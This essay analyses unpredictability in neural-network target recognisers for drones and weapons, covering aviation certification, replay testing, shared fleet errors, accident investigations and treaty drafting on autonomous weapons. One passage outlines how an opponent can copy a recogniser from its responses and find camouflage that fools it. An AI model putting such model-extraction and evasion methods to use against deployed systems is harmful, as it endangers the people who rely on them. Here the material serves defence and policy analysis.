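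EASA published the second issue of this guidance in March 2024 and proposed a third on 3 June 2026, opening a ten-week consultation. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, which the earlier guidance had not fully covered. On 10 November 2025, the agency also published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA still described both the third issue and the specifications as proposals in its September 2026 summary.

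The matching industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies' joint committee, describes a first issue limited to models that learn offline from examples with known answers and do not adapt in use. The first issue also excludes aviation's two most critical software levels, A and B, which cover failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

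The same committee's documents show how easily people confuse the two kinds of unpredictability. The EUROCAE page attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, while the presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, which fits the frozen models in the standard much better. Bezzecchi and colleagues overstate the predictability of such models when they write that the outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable" and that similar inputs get consistent answers. A frozen model's outputs need not be random, but similar inputs can get very different answers, as Szegedy and colleagues showed when they found almost identical images that received different labels.

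In the United States, the FAA is working through individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, for a small neural network that suggests favourable cruising altitudes to pilots, such as ones that save fuel. The company chose it because a mistake would have little effect on safety and the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the conditions in which the network should operate, the training data and the test results, and it and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules.

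The operating range is harder to define for camera images than for a few measurements. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offer what they call a first rigorous description of such ranges for aviation. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its network.

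For the two-sensor network, the range could be "both readings between 0 and 1", and one line of code could reject a reading of 3. For a target recogniser, it might be "daylight, no snow, vehicles 200 to 1,000 metres away". Those conditions describe the scene rather than the pixel values, so the software would need some other way to tell whether it was still inside the range, such as a clock, a weather report or a rangefinder. An army can ground its drones when it snows, just as an airline can keep its aircraft out of conditions that the makers did not approve, but it can't stop the enemy from putting an unfamiliar net over a tank.

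## Choosing remedies and investigating failures

Suppose a drone's recogniser misreads the target on 80 of 1,000 recorded test approaches, and the engineers can make only one improvement. They could make the software repeatable, fit a better camera or retrain the network. To choose, they take several frames from each failed approach and replay each frame many times.

| What the replays show | Approaches | Probable cause | What may help |
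|---|---|---|---|
| The same frame gets different labels | 5 | Chance in the software | Fixed starting numbers, reproducible arithmetic |
| Each frame keeps its label, but the frames disagree | 15 | Sensor noise | A better camera, averaging over frames |
| Every frame gets the same wrong label every time | 60 | A fixed error | Wider tests, proofs, retraining, a narrower operating range |

Removing the randomness completely would eliminate at most 5 of the 80 errors, and probably fewer, because a repeatable recogniser may give the wrong label every time. The better camera would mainly help with the 15, though it might also correct some of the 60 if those pictures were too coarse for anyone to tell a tank from a tractor.

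### Why a remedy fails on the wrong cause

Engineers who are used to random faults tend to repeat a test until they trust the result. Suppose a recogniser has a fixed error that one scene in 10,000 triggers. A random sample of 1,000 scenes has a 9.5% chance of including such a scene, and rerunning the same scenes 100 times does not raise that chance. Testing 100,000 different scenes would take the same number of runs and would almost certainly find the error.

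New scenes also do little to address randomness. If randomness in the software makes one answer in 100 wrong regardless of what the picture shows, testers who add snow and netting will find about ten errors in every thousand new pictures. Retraining on those ten would achieve little, because nothing in the pictures caused the errors. Grounding the drone when it snows would not lower its error rate either, because the rate would be the same in sunshine.

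A better sensor helps only if the software would have acted correctly on better information. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water that it might not be able to cross on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove on. The car already had the information that a better sensor would have provided. That same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating where and when they were likely to meet floods on faster roads, while its engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

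Engineers can narrow a machine's operating range quickly because they don't need to understand the fault first, but the machine can then no longer do part of its job. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May 2026 after its cars had entered construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the company began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The problem recurred in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and Waymo took its cars off freeways again (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

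It is unclear whether the June update failed to correct the old fault or the cars encountered a new one. Either way, an update that corrects the recorded cases may not correct similar ones. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator is now investigating whether the update meant to fix this worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo had installed it. Waymo's filings do not identify the faulty part of the software, and it may not have been a neural network. However, a developer who retrains a recogniser faces the same difficulty.

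### Errors shared across a fleet

The same error rate can produce scattered misreadings or the loss of a whole salvo, depending on whether the drones in the salvo share their errors. The table below gives the odds for 20 drones that each misread their target 5% of the time, an average of one failure per mission.

In the middle row, the drones share only some of their errors, as real fleets do. Suppose the target is under an unfamiliar net in 5% of missions, and each drone then has an 81% chance of viewing it from an angle that leads to a misreading. In the other 95% of missions, the chance of a misreading is 1%. Each drone's average error rate is still 0.05 × 81% + 0.95 × 1% = 5%.

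| Errors | At least one drone fails | Ten or more fail | All 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | About 1 in 90 million | About 1 in 10²⁶ |
| Partly shared | 22% | 5% | 0.07% |
| Fully shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The partly shared fleet rarely loses all 20 drones, but it loses at least half of them about as often as the fully shared fleet does. A planner who assumed independent errors would underestimate that risk by a factor of several million. Testers can find out which kind of fleet they have by sending two drones past the same targets and counting how often both fail. With these figures, when one drone is wrong, the other is also wrong 5% of the time if the errors are independent, 66% if they are partly shared, and always if they are fully shared.

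Waymo's cars provide a small example of a shared error. *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (Waymo, 2024) describes a pickup truck in Phoenix that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. One Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA records that on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Seven such failures on one day would be a strange coincidence if they were independent, but the filing doesn't give the number of cars that passed the same cones correctly, so we can't tell from it how much of the fleet shared the error.

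Engineers often protect a system against faults by installing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But three copies of one deterministic network always give the same output for the same image, so the error rate stays at 5%. A majority vote among three drones from the partly shared fleet, each with its own view, would only reduce it to 4.6%. Voting still protects against a damaged memory chip in one copy.

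A vote among three different networks should do better, though perhaps not by much if their makers trained them on the same pictures. In the test with slightly brightened and darkened photographs, a small open model tended to change its answer on the same pictures as GPT-5.5. A buyer should measure how often the networks fail on the same pictures before relying on the vote.

Making software repeatable can also turn independent errors into shared ones. Suppose each drone's tracker draws random numbers, and an unlucky series of draws makes it lose the target in 5% of missions. If engineers load the same starting number into all 20 drones to make tests repeatable, and the drones receive nearly the same images, one unlucky series could make the whole fleet lose the target. It is safer to give each drone its own starting number and record it. Engineers can then repeat the draws from any flight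 without having all the drones use the same series.

### What a repeatable failure gives an opponent

If a drone's errors were purely random, an enemy who saw it miss a tank would learn little, because the next drone would still have a 95% chance of being right. The enemy learns much more from a fixed error, because whatever hid the tank from one drone will hide it from every drone with the same weights, as long as they receive a similar enough picture.

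An opponent can search for a model's weaknesses deliberately instead of waiting to find one by luck. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas explains that an opponent can record a model's responses to many inputs, use them to build a close copy, and look for weaknesses in the copy. This works best when the opponent already knows something about the model. It is harder to do on a battlefield, because the opponent sees only whether a drone attacked, and a drone may have turned away because of jamming or a broken part. The opponent also can't control the light or the drone's angle of approach.

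The drone's owner benefits from repeatability too. An engineer who receives the image from a failed attack can reproduce the failure, retrain the network and test the new version on the same image. How long the enemy's trick keeps working then depends largely on how quickly the owner notices it and updates the fleet.

Using several different networks limits the damage in the meantime. Suppose the owner divides the 20 drones among four networks, five drones to each, and the enemy finds camouflage that always fools one network and fools drones with the other three 20% of the time. On average it fools 5 + 15 × 0.2 = 8 drones instead of 20. But the owner has to test and maintain four networks, and the extra ones may also be worse. If the best one is wrong 5% of the time and the other three 7%, the average number of failures per mission without any camouflage rises from 1 to 1.3. Many commanders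 would probably accept that to avoid losing a whole salvo to one trick, but it isn't worthwhile against an enemy who has no means of studying the drones.

Using different networks on different drones works better if the enemy can't tell which drone carries which network, so the owner could assign them at random before launch, and the operators would keep a record. Every network would still be frozen and tested, so the randomness would add no untested behaviour. Adding random noise to each image is a less promising defence because it may lower accuracy on ordinary targets, and a patient opponent can look for camouflage that works despite the noise.

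### The loss of Ariane 501

The best-documented case of identical computers failing together is the loss of Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that had worked on the Ariane 4.

The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure its position and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was in use, and the other was running as a backup with identical hardware and software. After lift-off, both were still running a routine meant to align them before launch. This was useful on Ariane 4 if the countdown was held late, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5 once the rocket had left the ground. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into an integer.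 Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed.

The specification required a unit's computer to shut down after any such error. The backup shut down 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

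Shutting down a unit makes sense if it has a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware faults. Both units were healthy, but the rule shut them both down. A third identical unit would almost certainly have shut down too.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such a conversion error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, believing that these variables could not grow too large or had a wide safety margin. But the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against a flight path. Ariane 4's successful flights did not show that the number was safe, because that rocket's speed had never pushed it past the limit.

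Nobody foresaw the Ariane 5 failure, but the board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed it. The project had run many simulations of complete flights, but from 1992 it planned to simulate the reference systems in software instead of using the real units. Testers could miss a fault in a neural weapon controller in the same way if they replaced the camera and recogniser with a program that always reported the target's position correctly.

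### Working back from an accident

Investigators should start by saving the exact software that was running, because a manufacturer may replace it within hours. For a neural weapon, that means the weights, the compiled engine file, the settings and any random seeds. They also need the sensor data. The Ariane investigators received details of the error by radio only from the first unit to fail. To get them from the active unit, they had to find it on the ground. The Inquiry Board recommended that rockets transmit more data when a part fails.

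A one-way attack drone usually destroys its own records. Its makers could have it transmit its last images, if jamming doesn't block the signal, but compressing them to save bandwidth might change how the network labels them on replay. Drones that return from missions, or test flights over similar ground, may be a better source of exact recordings.

Investigators should next run the saved software on the saved data. For Ariane, simulations with the real flight path reproduced the whole chain of events in the reference systems. If a replay doesn't reproduce the failure, chance may have played a part, but investigators should first check that they have restored the complete internal state.

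The Patriot air-defence battery that failed to track an incoming Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 shows why. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that a software fault made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran, and that it had been running for over 100 hours. An investigator who replayed only the final minute of radar data on a freshly started system would probably have seen it track the missile correctly, and might have attributed the failure to chance. The Army already knew part of the problem from Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy after eight hours. GAO notes that the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

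Once the failure repeats, investigators change one feature of the input at a time to see which ones matter. A failure may require a specific combination of features, as it did when Britain's flight-planning computers failed on 28 August 2023. The main system and its backup both stopped within 20 seconds of receiving one flight plan, although the backup had separate hardware, power and data feeds. NATS, which runs the country's air traffic control, reports that the software had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018. This plan combined six attributes, and the software would have processed it normally if any one had been missing.

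*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the CAA, the UK aviation regulator, set up, traces the failure to two places that share the code DVL. The plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and European flight-planning software had added Deauville in France. The British software treated one as the other and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. Earlier flights on the route had caused no trouble because their exact tracks were different.

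Six attributes that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, but investigators need only six trials to confirm that each attribute is necessary, leaving out a different one each time. A condition that requires all six can be so rare that it easily looks like chance. If each attribute appeared independently in one plan in 16, all six would appear together in about one plan in 17 million.

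On the day, the engineers first tried to fix the failure by restarting the software, and later by switching the hardware off and on. The log did not show which plan was responsible, and more than four hours passed before the manufacturer worked out that the system kept receiving one particular message. Its staff moved that message to a separate queue before they knew why it caused the failure, and automatic processing resumed about an hour and a half later. NATS then installed a filter to block similar plans, and corrected the software three weeks after the failure.

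A tester could have foreseen trouble with duplicate codes in general without guessing which flight would cause it. The CAA panel points out that the industry knew about duplicate codes, and NATS's own requirements included a check that would have dealt with the problem, but the manufacturer accidentally left it out of the software. NATS maintains that it could not reasonably have forecast the failure, which is fair only for this particular flight plan.

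Ariane and the flight-planning system ran hand-written code, so investigators could find the faulty steps and programmers could correct them. A neural recogniser seldom has a single faulty weight to correct. Investigators may only be able to describe the inputs that cause the error, such as "tracked vehicles under nets, seen from behind". They can test this description by predicting how the network will label new pictures, some that fit it and some that differ from it in one respect, and then running the network on them. If the predictions hold, engineers can retrain the network on pictures that fit the description, and commanders can keep the drone away from places where it is likely to encounter such inputs until the new version has passed its tests.

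## Reading and drafting weapons policy on unpredictability

Engineers can find out whether chance caused a failed attack by replaying it. The diplomats, lawyers and campaigners who write about such weapons rarely have a recording to replay, and many of them use "unpredictable" to cover random draws, unfamiliar targets, learning during use and the confusion of battle. The word is usually fair as a warning, but it causes problems in a rule, because a ban aimed at one source of unpredictability may not cover a weapon that has another.

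### How the ICRC defines predictability

In its 2019 report, the ICRC separates reliability, which is about how often a system fails, from predictability, which is about what it will do in particular circumstances. It distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing how a system carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome. One of its examples is a loitering weapon that waits in the air until it detects a certain type of radar signal and then attacks the source. The weapon may do this without fail, and everyone may know how it works, but the user does not know which radar it will attack, when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

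The distinction works well for that weapon but is harder to apply to a neural network. According to the ICRC, machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, because "the process by which the system functions is unpredictable". Yet the process in a frozen network is a fixed list of multiplications and additions, which its engineers can print in full. They can't give a short explanation of an output, and they can't know the output for a new image without running the network on it. The narrow sense covers knowing a process, explaining it and forecasting its result, which are three different abilities.

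When a drone picks its route by a random draw, its designers know the process completely, including the odds, but nobody knows which way the drone will go. Under a literal reading of the ICRC's definitions, this drone is predictable in the narrow sense and the frozen recogniser is unpredictable, although only the drone involves chance.

The ICRC also uses "deterministic" for hand-written, rule-based software, so a reader may conclude that a neural network can't be deterministic, although a frozen one normally is. But the ICRC doesn't equate "deterministic" with "safe", and it accepts that deterministic systems can be unpredictable in the broad sense. It also distinguishes off-line learning, which ends before use, from online learning, which continues during use. A careful reader can therefore classify a frozen network correctly from the 2019 report, though the vocabulary makes this harder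 than necessary.

In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC groups together weapons whose workings are opaque, weapons whose functioning changes after an attack begins, and swarms whose behaviour people can describe only with a probability distribution. The grouping makes sense because the ICRC is asking whether a weapon's user can judge an attack lawful, and all three make that judgment harder. But these properties need not occur together. A frozen recogniser is opaque but does not change after launch. Even a swarm described with probabilities may use no random numbers, since people also use probabilities for what they don't know, such as exactly where the wind will push each drone.

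The same paper lists hazards that have little to do with how the software works, such as hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. These hazards are largely absent in peacetime, so the ICRC calls the operation of autonomous weapons in war "inherently less reliable". The ICRC's point would hold even if a peacetime test showed that the software was deterministic and accurate on the test range.

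### Appeals, campaigns and national positions

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They wanted a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Their example was weapons controlled by machine learning, which they described as fundamentally unpredictable software that writes itself.

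"Writes itself" reasonably describes training, in which an algorithm rather than a programmer sets the weights, but it does not describe a frozen network in flight. Someone who takes the phrase literally will picture a weapon rewriting its own code over the battlefield, and may think that forbidding this would solve the problem. The example also covers more than the rule it illustrates. If a navy has tested a frozen recogniser thoroughly on warships and uses it only in open sea with no civilian traffic, its officers may be able to predict the effects quite well.

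The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, gives two reasons for concern on the risks page of its website autonomousweapons.org. Machine-learning algorithms interact with changing surroundings in ways that are extremely hard to predict, and designers make autonomous weapons unpredictable on purpose to keep ahead of the enemy. The first reason is about novel inputs and feedback loops, which testers can study with new scenes and simulated flights. The second would apply to a drone that randomises its route or its evasive turns. It makes little sense for a target recogniser, because an army gains nothing if its drone labels the same tank differently from one day to the next.

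Engineers also add to the confusion. Stadelmann and colleagues used "stochastic" in the engineers' statistical sense in the title of their article for military readers. An officer who remembers only the title could easily expect the weapon to behave differently each time.

China's position focuses on weapons that learn during use. Its 2022 *Working Paper of the People's Republic of China on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout, nobody can stop it, its effects are indiscriminate, and it evolves. China uses "evolves" to mean that the device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. This combines learning with unexpected behaviour, though either can occur without the other. A recogniser with frozen weights can still behave in ways nobody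 expected, and a controller that keeps learning a small correction for wind could remain predictable. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. On that reading, any weapon with frozen weights is acceptable, however badly it handles a new kind of target.

American policy focuses more on evidence than on how the software works. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires autonomous weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and requires new testing when the system changes. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) calls for rigorous testing of all military AI. For systems that learn or update continuously, it adds a duty to check that critical safety features have not degraded. This is better than a single rule against unpredictability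 because it applies the same duty to every system and adds another where learning in use creates an extra problem. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and the directive's phrase "as anticipated" doesn't specify who must anticipate the weapon's behavior or how well.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) is probably the most careful treatment of unpredictability in the policy literature. Arthur Holland Michel wrote it for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He distinguishes technical predictability, roughly whether a system performs as well in use as it did in testing, from operational predictability, whether people can anticipate its individual actions. His example is an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone never fails, the people who send it in do not know what it will find, so they can't know exactly what it will do. He treats understandability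 as a separate matter that depends on who is trying to understand the system.

Holland Michel's terms remove most of the confusion between the weapon and its surroundings, but they do not separate chance from fixed error. Suppose one recogniser always misreads tanks under a new type of net, and another misreads tanks at random. Both could perform worse than they did in testing, and both would then be technically unpredictable. A procurement officer who uses his framework still needs a replay test to tell them apart.

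### Why the two kinds get mixed

For decades, programmers wrote nearly all weapon software by hand. It usually gave the same output for the same input, and engineers could usually trace the reason, so people had little reason to separate the two properties and came to use "deterministic" for both. Frozen neural networks also give the same output for the same input, but engineers mostly can't trace the reason. Writers who want to make this last point therefore call the networks "non-deterministic".

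The frozen network in a drone does not learn in flight, and it gives the same output for the same input. Several half-truths can lead people to assume otherwise. A recogniser's scores look like odds, and chance did play a part in its training. People also say that "AI learns", in the present tense, and many have used a chatbot that answers the same question differently twice.

The mistake is also natural for the person operating the weapon. Suppose a drone attacks a lorry on a road on Monday and ignores one on the same road on Wednesday. The software may have drawn a random number, the second lorry may have been at a slightly different angle, or a technician may have loaded new weights on Tuesday night. These look identical on the operator's screen, so "unpredictable" accurately describes the operator's experience but doesn't identify the cause.

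### The legal case for ignoring the cause

A lawyer may object that it doesn't matter whether a weapon is deterministic or random, because international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, regulates what an attack does to people. A drone that strikes a bus harms the passengers just as much in either case. Article 51 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. It also forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Neither rule depends on why a weapon is hard to predict.

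The states negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took the same approach. They meet as the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The 18 December version of their draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of such weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This wording covers random draws, fixed errors and learning in use if they lead to effects that nobody can anticipate or limit.

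Landmines are good evidence for this view. The trigger of an anti-personnel mine is well understood and involves no chance, but most states have banned the weapon because of what it does. A rule about effects is also harder to evade. If a treaty forbade random-number generators, a manufacturer could remove the generator and keep an unreliable recogniser.

Some safeguards work whatever the cause of a wrong attack. The December text tells states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out by itself. A drone limited to one attack can make at most one wrong attack, whether a random draw or a fixed error causes it.

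The law does not demand certainty either. If half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point, and they scatter equally in all directions on a bell curve, the chance that a shell lands more than 200 metres away is 0.5¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. The gunner can't predict where the next shell will fall but can be fairly confident that it won't hit a school half a kilometre away. This weapon's effects are foreseeable even though it is, for practical purposes, stochastic. A deterministic weapon that uses a frozen recogniser may well be harder to judge, because nobody can draw such a curve for the recogniser unless the test scenes resemble the battlefield.

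The lawyer is right that the basic prohibition should stay neutral about causes. But the people who apply it must decide what counts as evidence that someone can anticipate a weapon's effects, and the lawyer's argument is too limited to help them do so.

### Where the cause still matters

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers usually do this in a weapons review before the weapon goes into service. For a frozen recogniser, the reviewer needs to know how widely the test scenes varied, and learns little from a hundred repeats of the same scene. If a drone's controller picks its route at random, she needs a list of the possible routes and the probability of each, and should consider each route as if the drone were certain to take it. If the weapon learns in use, its weights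 may have changed since testing by the time it attacks, so she has to review the learning process or insist that the learning be turned off.

The December text asks for a legal review of modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. With hand-written software, a programmer can often judge this by reading the changes. Retraining a network, however, may change nearly every weight slightly, and the size of those changes is a poor guide to their effect. Shaya found that adding training images for some vehicles made a network worse at recognising others. Testers therefore have to run the updated network before lawyers can decide whether it needs a legal review.

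Determinism may affect what the law requires of a commander. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Suppose planners have recent photographs of a parked radar and of an ambulance station beside it. Before launch, they could run the drone's frozen recogniser on the photographs and see whether it labels an ambulance as a radar vehicle. If the recogniser chose its labels partly by chance, one run would show little and they would need many. The Protocol does not mention such a check, and the photographs will differ somewhat from what the drone's camera records. But the check takes only seconds, so a commander who skipped it and then hit the ambulance would have to justify that decision.

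There is also uncertainty that no software could remove. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A recogniser could correctly label it "bus" on every run, and the attack would still be unlawful. The ICRC therefore wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Better tests of the network would not remove the need for this restriction, because whether the bus is a lawful target depends on its use, not its appearance.

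### The Geneva group's 2026 report

The Geneva group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The UN's disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning parts of a possible agreement whose legal status the states left open.

Paragraph 25, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes what the elements apply to. It covers any set of weapons and other technology, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator stepping in. The quoted text does not mention AI, learning or randomness. According to an unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said on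 the last day that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to base it on what the system was designed for. A drone with a frozen recogniser is therefore covered on the same terms as one that randomises or learns.

Sari sees a problem in the words "operating together". Earlier drafts described the components as "functionally integrated", as a launcher and its missile are. In a network of sensors and weapons, a drone may find the target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third device may attack. Because these roles may change from one engagement to the next, Sari concludes that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination of devices makes up the weapon.

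The weapon, as paragraph 25 describes it, can keep changing even when the recogniser's weights are frozen. A recogniser's test results hold for the sensor that supplied the test images. The US Air Force program that expected 90% accuracy got about 25% after changes that included the sensor and angle. If any suitable camera in the network can feed the recogniser, somebody has to test it with all of them or restrict which ones it may use.

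Sari also quotes the chair's explanation that the new wording keeps the old meaning while avoiding terms that delegations might understand differently. This is a normal way to reach consensus, and it helps explain why diplomatic texts leave words such as "predictable" undefined, since some delegates discover that they disagree once they define a term.

Paragraph 39 of the July draft, as the ICRC describes it, required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how weapons operate. A frozen recogniser would meet some of these requirements more easily than others. Its owner can make it traceable by saving the weights and the images, and testers can measure its reliability for a given set of conditions, but explaining a particular output is much harder. The recogniser is predictable if that means it gives the same outputs when old images are replayed, but it may not be if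 that means people can foresee its outputs on new images. A state could honestly claim to comply by choosing the easier meaning.

Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms and had no shared interpretation. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records the chair's response on 3 September. He kept the paragraph but added text clarifying what the concepts meant in this context. He also thought understanding was hard to guarantee, so he replaced the duty to ensure it with a duty to ensure that people can understand.

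Presenting the adopted report the following week, he said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "in different circumstances" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting). A replay test alone would not meet this requirement, because it repeats a single set of circumstances. A state would also have to test its recogniser in snow, from other angles and with vehicles under nets.

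Paragraph 32 of the July draft contained the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. On the last day, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those it understood to reflect existing obligations and to apply to each state only as far as that state is already bound. On that reading, the paragraph leaves each government to decide what counts as anticipating an effect.

The December text addresses learning in use by requiring that the system cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The parameters are presumably the area, the time limit, the permitted types of target and the like. If the permitted type is "tank", a drone could adjust its recogniser's weights every minute, gradually changing which objects it labels as tanks, without modifying that parameter. The duty would cover that drone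 only if "parameters" included the weights, or if a change in which objects it labels as tanks amounted to a change of mission. Türkiye's statement shows that a provision on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day, as paragraph 36(d). Türkiye understands it to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised, which would allow the drone in this example.

The December or July wording is worth checking against the adopted document, since delegates kept changing the text until the final evening. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the final report does not fully reflect the group's progress, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

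### The November mandate

The group recommended that the convention's review conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. Three days before the conference decided, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. On 21 November 2026, states agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

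In September, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. If that view prevails, each government will also decide for itself what "predictable" means. The wording of definitions will then matter more, because no common body will interpret them. The experts have two years to settle whether a requirement means that an output must be repeatable, foreseeable, or explainable.

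### Three sample clauses

Drafters can test a clause much as engineers test a network, by running it on cases and looking at what comes out. Take three hypothetical drones:

- The first has a frozen recogniser that mistakes civilian lorries for tanks in 1.7% of scenes without snow and in 30% of scenes with snow.
- The second has fixed weights and approaches ships from the north with probability 0.6 and from the south with probability 0.4, choosing by a random draw on each flight.
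- The third adjusts its recogniser's weights every few minutes from the images it collects, by a fixed rule that uses no random numbers.

**Clause A: "Once a state has approved a weapon's software, no part of it, including the weights, may change until a person approves a new version."**

This clause rules out the third drone and permits the other two. It is fairly easy to apply, but the drafters should say that a tracker may still update its stored picture of a target. Otherwise someone will argue that this memory is part of the software. The clause does not address the first drone's trouble with snow. It also allows a technician to load new weights every week, so it needs a companion clause that requires testing each version.

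**Clause B: "Given the same sensor data and the same stored data at the start, the software must always produce the same commands."**

Demands for "deterministic" software usually mean something like this: identical data must always produce identical behaviour. The first drone complies, since it mistakes the same lorries for tanks every time. The second does not, because two flights with identical data can begin with different turns. The third also complies, which may surprise the drafters, since its weights change. Those weights are stored data, and if the drone starts from the same weights and receives the same images, it always ends up with the same new weights.

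Small changes in the clause's wording greatly change what it forbids. Without "the same stored data", it would forbid an ordinary tracker, because a tracker's response to an image depends partly on earlier images. If "stored data" includes the random-number generator's starting number, the second drone also complies, because the same starting number always produces the same route.

If both routes are lawful, forcing the second drone to comply would make it less effective without making it more lawful or protecting civilians any better. Against a crew that has studied earlier attacks, a drone that always takes the same route gets through 20% of the time, compared with 44% for the one that mixes its routes. Repeatable software is useful, mainly because testers and investigators can reproduce what happened, but they could also do that if the rules required the random numbers to be recorded instead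 of banning them.

**Clause C: "A commander may launch the weapon only if tests in conditions like those of the planned attack show, with 95% confidence, that it will mistake a protected object for a target in fewer than 5% of encounters."**

The 5% limit is only an illustration, and a number this high would be hard to defend for a weapon used near civilians. In summer, the first drone would make about five mistakes in a test of 300 scenes. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is then below about 3.5%, so the commander may launch. In snow, it would make about 90 mistakes in the same test, so she may not. Clause C is the only one of the three that affects the first drone, and it gives the right result in both conditions.

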